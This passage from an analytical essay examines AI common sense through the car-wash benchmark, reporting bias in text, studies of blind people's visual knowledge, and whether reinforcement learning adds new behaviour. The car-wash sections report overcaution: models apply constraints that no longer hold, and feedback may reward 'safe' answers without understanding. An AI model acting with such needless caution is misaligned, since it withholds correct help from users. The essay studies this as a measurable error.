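All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well they all did. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 18% of its answers to versions with the constraint removed, it acted as if the constraint still applied, so it ranked fourth on balanced accuracy. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the people. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same people's judgements were used to decide which questions to keep.

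Models still fairly often missed one kind of constraint, where something has to be physically present at the destination, as with the car wash. Sixteen of the pairs involved this constraint, and the ten models together chose the right action 73% of the time when it applied, compared with at least 92% for each of the other kinds. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time on these questions and every time on the others, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 100%. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

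The pairs also help answer the complaint that the question is ambiguous. Li and colleagues discarded any question on which people disagreed, and models still made both kinds of error. But the complaint may be partly right about the original question. Fifteen candidates failed the human checks even after a rewrite, and one of them has the label that an earlier benchmark by the same researchers used for its car wash question. They don't report which check it failed, so the failure may have had nothing to do with people wanting to walk.

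People rated the removed versions as somewhat less natural than the active ones, at roughly 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 compared with about 4. A model may treat an odd question as a trick, so some of the excess caution could come from the wording.

### How the answer changes with distance

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. They calculated a score from the probabilities each model gave to the two answers:

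s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is positive when the model favours walking at distance d and negative when it favours driving. The researchers calculated it for a car wash and, for comparison, a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car determined the model's choice, the car wash score would be negative at every distance.

In fact, the car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop scores, only from a lower starting point:

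s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here δ is a negative number representing the effect of the constraint. Its average ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. For Qwen3-32B, the score at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. Even a score of 4.9 means odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour of walking. The model switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would still have recommended walking to a car wash a kilometre away, which would leave the car behind.

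One model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so a small shift was enough to make it choose to drive. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences a model's decision but does not determine it.

This is good evidence that the models know something about the constraint, since δ would otherwise be close to zero. It also supports the idea that a prominent cue outweighs this knowledge. In a separate benchmark of free-form answers from 14 models, average accuracy rose from 70% to 84% when the researchers weakened the misleading cue, for example by making the destination further away.

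The scores come from an instant choice, though, with no chance to write any reasoning first. This matters because GPT-OSS-120B was right on all six wordings of the car wash question here but in only one of Wunderlich's ten attempts. The researchers also didn't measure how people's answers change with distance. Some of the people who told Rapidata they would walk 50 metres would surely drive if the car wash was 5 kilometres away, so their answers might follow a similar curve. A constraint can also be one influence among several and still determine the choice every time. When the question was about getting a heavy purchase home, the scores again followed distance, but four of six models chose correctly at every distance tested.

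### Prompts under paired scoring

With paired questions, researchers can also check whether a prompt improves judgement or only makes a model more cautious. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, telling them to think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised p_A by 0.004 and p_R by 0.049, so its selectivity fell.

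All of GPT-5.4's misses were on questions in which something had to be present at the destination, so the list of conditions fixed almost none of them. This is hard to reconcile with Jo's success on Sonnet 4.5. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues asked for the answer on the first line. A model that does no private reasoning first would then answer before listing any conditions, which is the problem Jo found in the long prompt.

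With another prompt, models had to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek-R1 then far more often applied constraints that were absent, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on the active versions hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed this drop.

### Newer models

The results for models from later in 2026 are mostly informal. Opper runs a service in which several models answer the same question and can respond to one another. In one session it recorded, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and three other models agreed on driving. In another, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 argued for walking, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured driving. In a third, Opus 4.8 recommended driving and GPT-5.5 recommended walking. When a user put the car wash two feet away, according to Opper's summary, five of six models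 first preferred walking but switched to driving after Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed out that the car would stay behind.

These sessions are anecdotes, but they show that some strong models still gave inconsistent answers months after the question went viral. Danilevsky was evidently too optimistic when she told IBM that the example would no longer work because models had learned it from Reddit. Familiarity helps in some cases. In a session where all six models chose driving, Opper recorded an answer from Sonar Pro that included the statement that most AI models fail this "car wash test". A correct answer to the famous question is therefore weak evidence of common sense, unless the same model also recommends walking when the errand is to buy a gift card.

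### What feedback would have to teach

When a prompt fixes a failure without supplying any facts, the model must already have had the knowledge. Jo's first experiment is a clear example, and it favours the selection view. Sonnet 4.5 had learned that the car has to be at the car wash without having a body or making a wasted trip there. It needed prompting to think about the goal before the distance, and post-training could plausibly make that a habit.

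Excess caution is harder to explain as a simple failure to select the right behaviour. One plausible cause is feedback that taught models which answer is safe without teaching them why. A penalty for answering "walk" to the car wash question would make "drive" more likely whether or not the model had considered where the car was. If every similar question in training contains a real constraint, a model that always answers "drive" earns as much reward as one that works out where the car needs to be.

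Automatic graders could make this worse. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade other models' answers using notes that described the hidden constraint. On versions of the questions where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no such mistakes when the notes left the constraint out. Using the faulty notes in training would penalize models for correctly judging that the constraint didn't apply.

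We don't know whether anything like this happened to the ten models. Their caution could also come from pretraining, since written advice tends to be cautious, or from a reasonable guess that driving 50 metres unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than arriving without the car. Li and colleagues tested the models only after post-training. Testing their base models on the same pairs would show whether the caution was there before any feedback.

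If feedback did cause it, the remedy may be better feedback rather than less feedback. A model trained on both versions of each question could no longer succeed by always recommending driving, because it would be wrong half the time.

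## How much of the physical world can be learned from words

The car wash failures mostly involve knowledge that models have but don't use. Models may lack other physical knowledge altogether, because people seldom write down what everyone can see. This reporting bias is the most concrete reason to expect gaps in what a model learns from text. Researchers can measure it fairly easily by counting words in a large collection of text and comparing the counts with how often things occur in the world.

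### More murders than breaths

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) used word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, while "breathed" appeared 725,000 times, or 1.9 million with "inhaled" and "exhaled" included. People "were late" about 15 times as often as they "were on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million miles.

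Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why people leave common knowledge out of their writing. People try to tell others something they don't already know, so they rarely write that they paid for a book and then owned it. People also prefer interesting subjects, so a report on a forest fire will cover the destroyed homes but probably not the dead chipmunks. Some knowledge, such as the fact that people can't grab things that are out of reach, may hardly ever come up because children have it before they can talk.

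But text also reveals obvious facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. The "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses often break. A program that counts explicit statements will miss these clues. Training rewards a language model for using them because they help it predict the next word.

### Black sheep and green bananas

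According to *language bias and black sheep* (2016), a post on a language-processing blog, "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French. In Korean, "white sheep" is more common, by 3 to 2. One reader replied that a more direct search gives the right answer. "Most sheep are white" had 64 hits on Google, while "most sheep are black" had two, and neither page made that claim.

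Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, studied the problem systematically. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana", or about 4.3 times as common. A learner that relied on these counts would estimate the probability that a banana is yellow like this:

P(yellow | banana) = count("yellow banana") / total count of all colours before "banana"

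If green and yellow were the only colours, the result would be 1/(1 + 4.32), or about 19%.

Paik and colleagues had crowd workers rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. For 198 of the objects, such as carrots, one colour dominates. Writers have little reason to mention these colours. On average, a colour word came before the names of such objects in about 6% of mentions, compared with 20% for things like shirts and cars, which can be almost any colour. Choosing the colour that books mention most often for each object gave the right answer for 43.9% of the single-colour objects. The small language models of the time did no better, and their answers were closer to the text than to people's judgements. The researchers concluded that reporting bias, the tendency to leave the obvious unsaid, "inherently limits" training on text alone.

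A year earlier, Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had found more mixed results. They compared how often people do various things in a lifetime with the probabilities that GPT-2 and two similar models gave to those actions. The models were more accurate than word counts for some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate for breathing. They exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the text did. When asked what happened after a man turned on a tap, GPT-2 produced "water gushed out of the sink" with one method of sampling words and "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere" with another.

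Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models could use clues like the "but" in the sentence about the glass, but trying to use them usually made the models' choices worse. In one sentence that a model wrongly ranked as plausible, a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, did not have watering eyes. The model had connected onions with tears but failed to account for the "not". So the clues that Gordon and Van Durme described were in the text, but the models of 2020 were not good enough to use them.

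Larger models did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the colour test to bigger systems, including four sizes of GPT-3, all trained only on text. The table shows the results for single-colour objects when the prompt included five solved examples. The last two columns show how closely the answers matched people's judgements and the counts from books, with 100 being a perfect match. The model sizes are outside estimates.

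| | Correct | Match with people | Match with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from books | 43.9% | 44.2 | 100 |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 19.7% | 21.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 32.3% | 35.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 53.5% | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 82.3% | 59.9 | 53.3 |

As the models grew, they at first matched both people's judgements and the book counts more closely. The largest one moved closer still to people's judgements but slightly away from the counts. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 80.8%. Liu and colleagues examined ten of its errors and found only one clear mistake, a claim that picnic baskets are red. The other nine seemed to come from ambiguous questions or the way the test was built.

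This is strong evidence against the claim that text can't teach a model obvious facts. It doesn't show how the models learned them, because the book counts cover only colours written next to the object's name. The largest models may have remembered longer passages that describe yellow bananas. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the models may have learned what "most" implies, which would fit the result of the search for white sheep, because every prompt asked about the colour of "most" objects of a kind. Either way, the knowledge came from text. Colour is an easy case, though, because a model needs only one word per object and somebody has usually written it down.

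### What people blind from birth know

Research on people who have never seen suggests that they can learn more about colour from explanation than the philosopher John Locke thought. Locke believed that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but believe that yellow is a texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles of similar animals. The two groups' piles matched closely for shape (a correlation of 0.81) and skin texture (0.77), but much less for colour (0.35).

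If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known more about colour than about shape or texture, because sighted people find colour the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants used few terms for their colour piles and largely agreed on them, while their descriptions of shapes varied a lot. Kim and colleagues therefore think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. The blind participants treated bats as having the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This method is little help with colour, because no one can infer that an elephant is grey from the fact that it is a mammal. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) likewise argue that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn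 the typical colours of animals.

Blind people can still understand a good deal about colour without knowing particular colours. The National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021) reports on a later study by the same laboratory, in which blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes the study in more detail. Blind and sighted people agreed that two fire engines are more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. The blind participants agreed less with one another about which colour an object has, and some thought polar bears were black, but they had a sensible reason. A black bear would absorb more heat in a cold place. (Polar bears do in fact have black skin under their fur.)

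Blind and sighted people differed most in the details. When Kim and colleagues had people put animals in order of size, the average order was almost the same in both groups, but individual blind participants made fewer distinctions between animals. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out that only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In an experiment described in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, participants represented words with silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but about equally often for objects they could pick up. Blind people's knowledge seems to be richest where they have first-hand experience, as defenders of embodiment would expect.

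Language models and blind people have almost opposite strengths in their knowledge of colour. GPT-3 could name the usual colour of most objects, perhaps because it had read far more descriptions than any person hears in a lifetime. The studies of blind people show that a learner can acquire a lot of visual knowledge without seeing, partly from language and partly by inference. They are weaker evidence about a learner with no body, because a blind adult has stroked a dog, climbed stairs and dropped things, and can use this experience to understand what others say about elephants.

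### Bodies, pianos and makeshift pillows

Some physical knowledge seems harder to get from text than the colour of a banana. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings covered how pleasant or exciting each word is, how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, and how much they use each part of the body when they deal with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the qualities that have little to do with the senses or movement, less close on the senses, and least close on the use of the body.

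The argument from embodiment predicts this pattern. But the ratings are reports of bodily experience, and a model without a body can only guess what people would report. A model might misjudge how much people associate their feet with a ladder and still know how somebody climbs one. The result is better evidence that human and model concepts differ than that models lack common sense.

In *Elements of World Knowledge* (2024), usually known as EWoK, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues tested knowledge more directly. They wrote pairs of short situations and asked which sentence fits which situation. For example, a piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns either left or right. If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on the right. A model that has learned this should satisfy the following condition:

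p("The piano is right of Ali" | Ali turns left) > p("The piano is right of Ali" | Ali turns right)

Comparing the same sentence in two situations prevents a model from succeeding just by preferring a common phrase. All 20 open models the researchers tested did worse than people. They did best on social matters, such as who is helping or deceiving whom, and worst on physical and spatial relations.

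People can answer the piano question with their eyes shut, and someone blind from birth would have no trouble with it, so a lack of eyesight doesn't explain the models' failures very well. People probably find such questions easy because they move around rooms, but a model could also work out the answer one step at a time. The test gave the models no chance to do this because it took the answer directly from their probabilities.

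Affordances are perhaps the hardest test for a learner that has only words. An affordance is a use that an object's physical properties make possible for a particular body, such as sitting on a crate. In an experiment by Glenberg and Robertson (2000), people read about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with either leaves or water. They judged the leaves sensible and the water absurd, although ordinary text rarely connects either with pillows. Latent semantic analysis, an early method of representing words by the contexts in which they appear, did not distinguish sensible substitutes from absurd ones.

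Jones, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (2022). Only GPT-3 distinguished the possible actions from the impossible ones, and its probabilities accounted for about a third of the difference in people's judgements. The title somewhat understates this result. The text-based method had failed completely in 2000, whereas the largest model in 2022 partly succeeded without any training on objects, much as the largest models had done better on colour.

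*On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* also compared GPT-3 with people. Text was enough for GPT-3 to match them on synonyms, opposites and the properties that things inherit from their category. Its weaknesses included ordering things by size and knowing which qualities an object needs. Blind people, too, are good at inferring an animal's properties from its category and less precise about its size. The two cases are very different, but in both, language seems to convey categories more easily than quantities. This is plausible because people often call a cow an animal but rarely say how big it is compared with a bear.

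### Models trained on pictures

Some evidence suggests that training on images helps, as it should if perception is what models trained only on text lack. In the study by Xu and colleagues, models with visual training gave ratings closer to people's on the qualities related to vision. Paik and colleagues found that training on images as well as text reduced the effect of reporting bias on colour but did not remove it.

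Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested 30 models on more than 1,700 questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (the sense of what is happening inside one's own body). They also compared the models' internal representations of words. The models trained on images did no better than the text-only models on either task. All the models did significantly worse on vision than on the other senses.

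This result fits poorly with the claim that models lack common sense because they lack perception. Models trained on images have something like sight, but the usual ones can't taste or smell, so if missing a sense were the main problem, they should do worst on taste and smell. The visual questions may simply have been harder, since the researchers report that the models struggled with spatial reasoning. Models can also answer many written questions about the senses from text, which would hide any benefit from having seen pictures. So the result counts against perception as a general remedy, but it doesn't show that perception is useless.

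Another explanation is that current models get less out of pictures than people do. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that image captions suffer from reporting bias too. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that 37 people are standing behind a field. The researchers searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, for four kinds of information and checked samples by hand. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions described where things were relative to one another, while the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%.

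They then tested models on simple pictures, such as two household objects with one on, under, or to the left or right of the other. People got everything right. In the table, "negation" means recognising which quality an object lacks, and "before or after" means telling whether a picture shows a moment before or after an event. The two CLIP models learned from LAION by matching pictures to captions.

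| | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LAION captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Small CLIP model | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| Large CLIP model | 28.4% | 59.0% | 12.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

The CLIP models could hardly tell left from right, even though the pictures clearly showed where a mug was. Their training rewarded them for noticing whatever distinguished one caption from another, and captions seldom mention left and right. Seeing a feature of the world does not seem to be enough to learn it if nothing in training depends on it, whereas a toddler who reaches to the wrong side of a mug finds out immediately.

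Kamath and colleagues also found that people can easily supply the missing information when asked. With the instructions from an older captioning project, two of 100 captions mentioned something absent and two described what came before or after. When the researchers asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Relevant extra data also helped models, though only modestly in the one experiment the researchers had the resources to run. Training a model on additional examples, 39% of them about counting, raised its counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples raised it to 50.7%.

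But their title overstates the evidence. Larger CLIP models got better at counting, and the researchers admit that trends among these models might not continue at much greater scale. GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, did very well on position. Their developers may have collected special data, used far more data of every kind, or both, but outsiders can't tell which. Even so, pictures remain a relative weakness, as Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions showed.

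### Whether physical failures are fundamental

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) are sceptical about how much models can learn about the physical world from text. Their survey of several hundred studies, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, calls a failure "fundamental" if it usually comes from how language models are built and appears across many tasks. They count failures of physical common sense as fundamental, citing mistakes about size and weight, spatial relations, gravity and affordances. In their view, people learn these things effortlessly through their bodies, and models struggle because they have only text.

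*Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2024) gives a good example of such mistakes. A player who can jump one metre has to get onto a two-metre platform using cubes, a cylinder and a sphere, each about a metre tall. Llama 2's answer was to balance a cube on top of the sphere. LLaVA, which was also given a picture of the scene, often included the sphere in its plans too. Models of this kind can answer that balls are round and that round things roll, so Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy conclude that the models have learned facts about single objects but can't combine them into a workable plan.

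The test is questionable, though. One cube should be enough by the puzzle's own numbers, since the player could jump onto it and then onto the platform. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy counted only staircases of three objects as fully correct, so a Llama 2 answer that mentioned one object scored low on its choice of objects. An answer that has the player stand on a cube resting on a ball is wrong under any scoring rule, but the scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were.

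A larger problem is that the survey's evidence for failures of physical common sense in text comes from studies published between 2021 and 2024, and many of the models they tested were small or are now obsolete. Paik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, calling the limits of text inherent, but a year later Liu and colleagues showed that a much larger text-only model got most of the colours right. By July 2026, the best model on the paired questions of Li and colleagues was about as good as people at telling when a constraint mattered. If these failures came from the basic design of language models, newer models with broadly the same design should not have improved so much.

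Still, the survey may be right about why older models failed, even if it is wrong that the failures would last. Many of today's strongest models have trained on pictures as well as text, and all the well-known assistants have gone through extensive post-training. Their success shows that a language model can answer most everyday physical questions without ever having had a body, but not that text alone was enough, because the pictures or the post-training could have supplied what text left out. The colour results don't have this problem, since GPT-3 and PaLM learned from text alone, but nobody seems to have run an equally clean test of affordances or spatial relations on a text-only base model as large as those developers train today.

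## Whether trial and error adds behaviour that pretraining did not supply

Post-training can fill gaps in a model's common sense only if it can produce behaviour that the base model lacked. To test whether reinforcement learning can do this, researchers have compared models before and after the training, mostly on mathematics, coding and search tasks, where a program can score the answers.

### Learning from a group of attempts

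Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of RL for language models. The model attempts one problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

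Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the car wash question eight times, saying "drive" twice and "walk" six times, and "drive" gets a reward of 1 while "walk" gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each "drive" has an advantage of about +1.7 and each "walk" about −0.6.

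If all eight answers are "walk", every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under GRPO, a model that always fails a problem gets no feedback on it, whereas Turing's pupil got a blow for each wrong guess at the poem. The model can therefore learn only from problems it sometimes gets right. This is a strong reason to suspect that RL mostly selects among behaviours the model already has. But the attempts are random samples, so a rare success will occasionally occur, and training can build on it.

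### Measuring what a model can already do

To find out whether a behaviour was there before RL, researchers give the untrained model many attempts. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A behaviour with a 1% chance per attempt will probably not appear in a quick test. In 256 attempts it appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include at least one of them:

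pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The researchers then average the result over all problems in a test.

If RL only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, pass@1 can rise much more than pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. For example, if RL raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 1% to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 points, but pass@256 rises by only about eight, because it was already about 92%. If RL creates an ability, the model should solve problems that it could not solve before RL, even in hundreds of attempts.

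No number of failures proves that a model could never succeed. A behaviour with a 0.1% chance per attempt will fail to appear in 256 attempts about 77% of the time, and with unlimited attempts even random typing would eventually produce the right answer. Whether trial and error selected an existing behaviour or created a new one therefore depends on how many attempts one considers realistic.

### Untrained models that catch up

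The best-known case for selection is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' performance on mathematics, coding and mathematical questions about pictures before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better on single attempts, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the models without RL caught up and usually overtook them.

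In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 2,000 hard math problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
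| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's first-attempt success rate on new problems, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Training seems to have concentrated the model on approaches that usually worked and nearly eliminated some rarer ones. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the same base model solved 23 at least once, while a version that other researchers had trained with RL solved 19, all among the 23. In a set of about 50 coding problems, the RL-trained model failed to solve four that the earlier model had solved, and solved one that it hadn't.

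A model can also reach a correct answer by luck, which would inflate the base model's score most, since it needs only one success. Yue and colleagues therefore read some solutions by hand. Among the hardest school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. One of the two competition solutions they print as correct is less convincing. It counts how many of a town's 900 residents own all four kinds of object. The model gets two totals wrong by 100 in the same direction, then subtracts one from the other, so the errors cancel out and it arrives at the right answer, 73.

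The researchers also tested a version of the small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger model, R1. This version beat the base model at every number of attempts, so imitation had added something that RL had not. However, R1 had learned through a lot of RL, so trial and error may have contributed indirectly to the small model's solutions.

These results are good evidence that RL on mathematics, as researchers practised it in 2025, mostly selected among behaviours the base model already had. The training runs were short by the standards of large companies, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained for much longer would eventually outperform the base model. They suggest that the base model both helps and limits RL. A model without pretraining would almost never produce a sensible sentence by chance, let alone a correct proof. Pretraining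 makes sensible attempts possible, but they rarely differ much from the kinds the model has already learned.

Selection can still be very useful. Taking the best of 256 attempts requires a way to recognise the best one. A person who asks for advice usually gets one answer, and an agent working on a live database may get only one attempt. In both cases, a model that is right 28% of the time is much better than one that is right 10% of the time, even if both could find the answer given enough attempts.

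### Agents that search for information

Mathematics problems contain all the information needed to solve them, but an agent that uses tools has to obtain information and decide what to do with it. This is closer to Sutton's idea of learning from the consequences of actions. Yue and colleagues hoped that RL with many rounds of interaction would produce more new behaviour than their experiments showed.

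Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a version of Qwen that could search a small set of paragraphs. They used 100 test problems of each of three kinds. Comparison questions needed two searches that the agent could plan from the start. Bridge questions needed one search to find out what to search for next. For example, the agent might have to find a film's director before looking up the director's nationality. Mathematics problems, with no searching allowed, served as a control.

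One copy of the model trained with GRPO on 200 search questions, and another trained to imitate expert searches on the same questions. Each model then got 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once.

| | Before training | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
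| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

On bridge questions, the pattern in mathematics was reversed. The RL-trained agent was slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but pulled ahead as the number of attempts increased. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarged the set of problems the agent could solve.

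That conclusion depends on very small counts. If each of the six bridge questions whose result changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The imitation-trained copy gained five mathematics problems and lost none, though its training contained no mathematics, so changes of this size can evidently occur for reasons unrelated to what the training taught. A problem that a model has a 1% chance of solving per attempt is more likely than not to go unsolved in 64 attempts, so the original model may well have been able to solve some of the five "new" problems.

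The comparison between RL and imitation is stronger. The RL-trained agent solved nine bridge questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, while the reverse happened only once. That split would be rather unlikely if the methods were equally good. Imitation had made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the imitation-trained agent used about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 before training and 46 after RL. A narrow set of expert examples can apparently teach an agent to search like an expert but leave it with few alternatives when that doesn't work.

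Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the gain is closer to selection than their conclusion suggests. Both the original and the RL-trained agent stopped benefiting after about two rounds of searching, so RL had not taught longer chains of searches. They say RL made the agent more likely to use strategies it already had, especially those that led to good use of the retrieved paragraphs.

*KARL* (2026), a Databricks report on search agents for company documents, presents larger gains as evidence that RL creates new behaviour. After three rounds of RL on questions about biomedical research, an agent's average score on one attempt matched the original model's best score in eight, and its best score in two attempts exceeded the original's best in 16. On a separate set of difficult search questions, one round of RL enabled the agent to solve, at least once, 37.2% of the problems that the original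 model had failed in all 16 attempts. The researchers had left those problems out of training.

Sixteen attempts are too few to support the strong interpretation. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 16 about 85% of the time. If RL raises that chance to 10%, the model will solve the problem at least once about 81% of the time, and selection alone could explain that improvement. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, models without RL training often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up.

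In *KARL*, an agent on a long search has to summarise what it has found so that it can continue. When the original model searched and the RL-trained model wrote the summaries, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. When the trained model searched and the original wrote the summaries, accuracy was only 46%. Trial and error had mostly improved the agent's judgement of what was worth remembering, which is much closer to everyday practical sense than knowing more facts about the documents.

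Both studies started from models that had already gone through post-training. Even if RL had clearly created new behaviour, the results would have shown what it added to a finished assistant, and the contribution of pretraining would still be uncertain.

### A key that stops working

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this uncertainty by writing all the pretraining text themselves. Their experiment probably comes closest so far to testing habits learned from text against the consequences of acting on them.

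Their models played a text game in which an obstacle such as a locked chest blocked the way out of a room. The player had two tools, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key opened the chest 80% of the time and the hammer did nothing. In 5% of cases the rule had changed, so the key never worked and the hammer always did. A failed attempt produced only the word "nothing", which could mean bad luck or a changed rule.

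An ideal player can work out how likely a change is. If v is the initial chance of a change and the key has failed k times, then:

belief that the rule has changed = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

With v = 0.05, the player's belief that the rule has changed rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. After two failures, the hammer therefore has a 57% chance of working. The key has about a 35% chance (43% × 80%), because the rule must be unchanged and the key must not jam again. A player with three attempts should therefore try the key twice and, if it fails both times, use the hammer.

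The researchers trained small language models from scratch on written records of nine million games. In the main version, a scripted player switched tools with a probability equal to the ideal belief, so it chose the hammer 21% of the time after one failure and 57% after two. The models matched these rates closely, at 22% and 56%. They learned when to switch from the key to the hammer solely from written records of the scripted player's failures.

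But a player can do better than copying these probabilities. With one attempt left after two failures, a player that chooses the hammer 57% of the time wins about 47% of games, while one that always chooses it wins 57%. RL, which rewarded the models for getting out of the room in time, moved them towards the better choice in both cases. Their use of the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. On new problems, they closed between 74% and 95% of the gap to perfect play.

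Here, trial and error clearly improved the use of knowledge that text had supplied. This doesn't show that RL was necessary, because the scripted player played badly. Imitating records of a player that always made the better choice might have produced the same improvement.

### When the text rarely shows the right response

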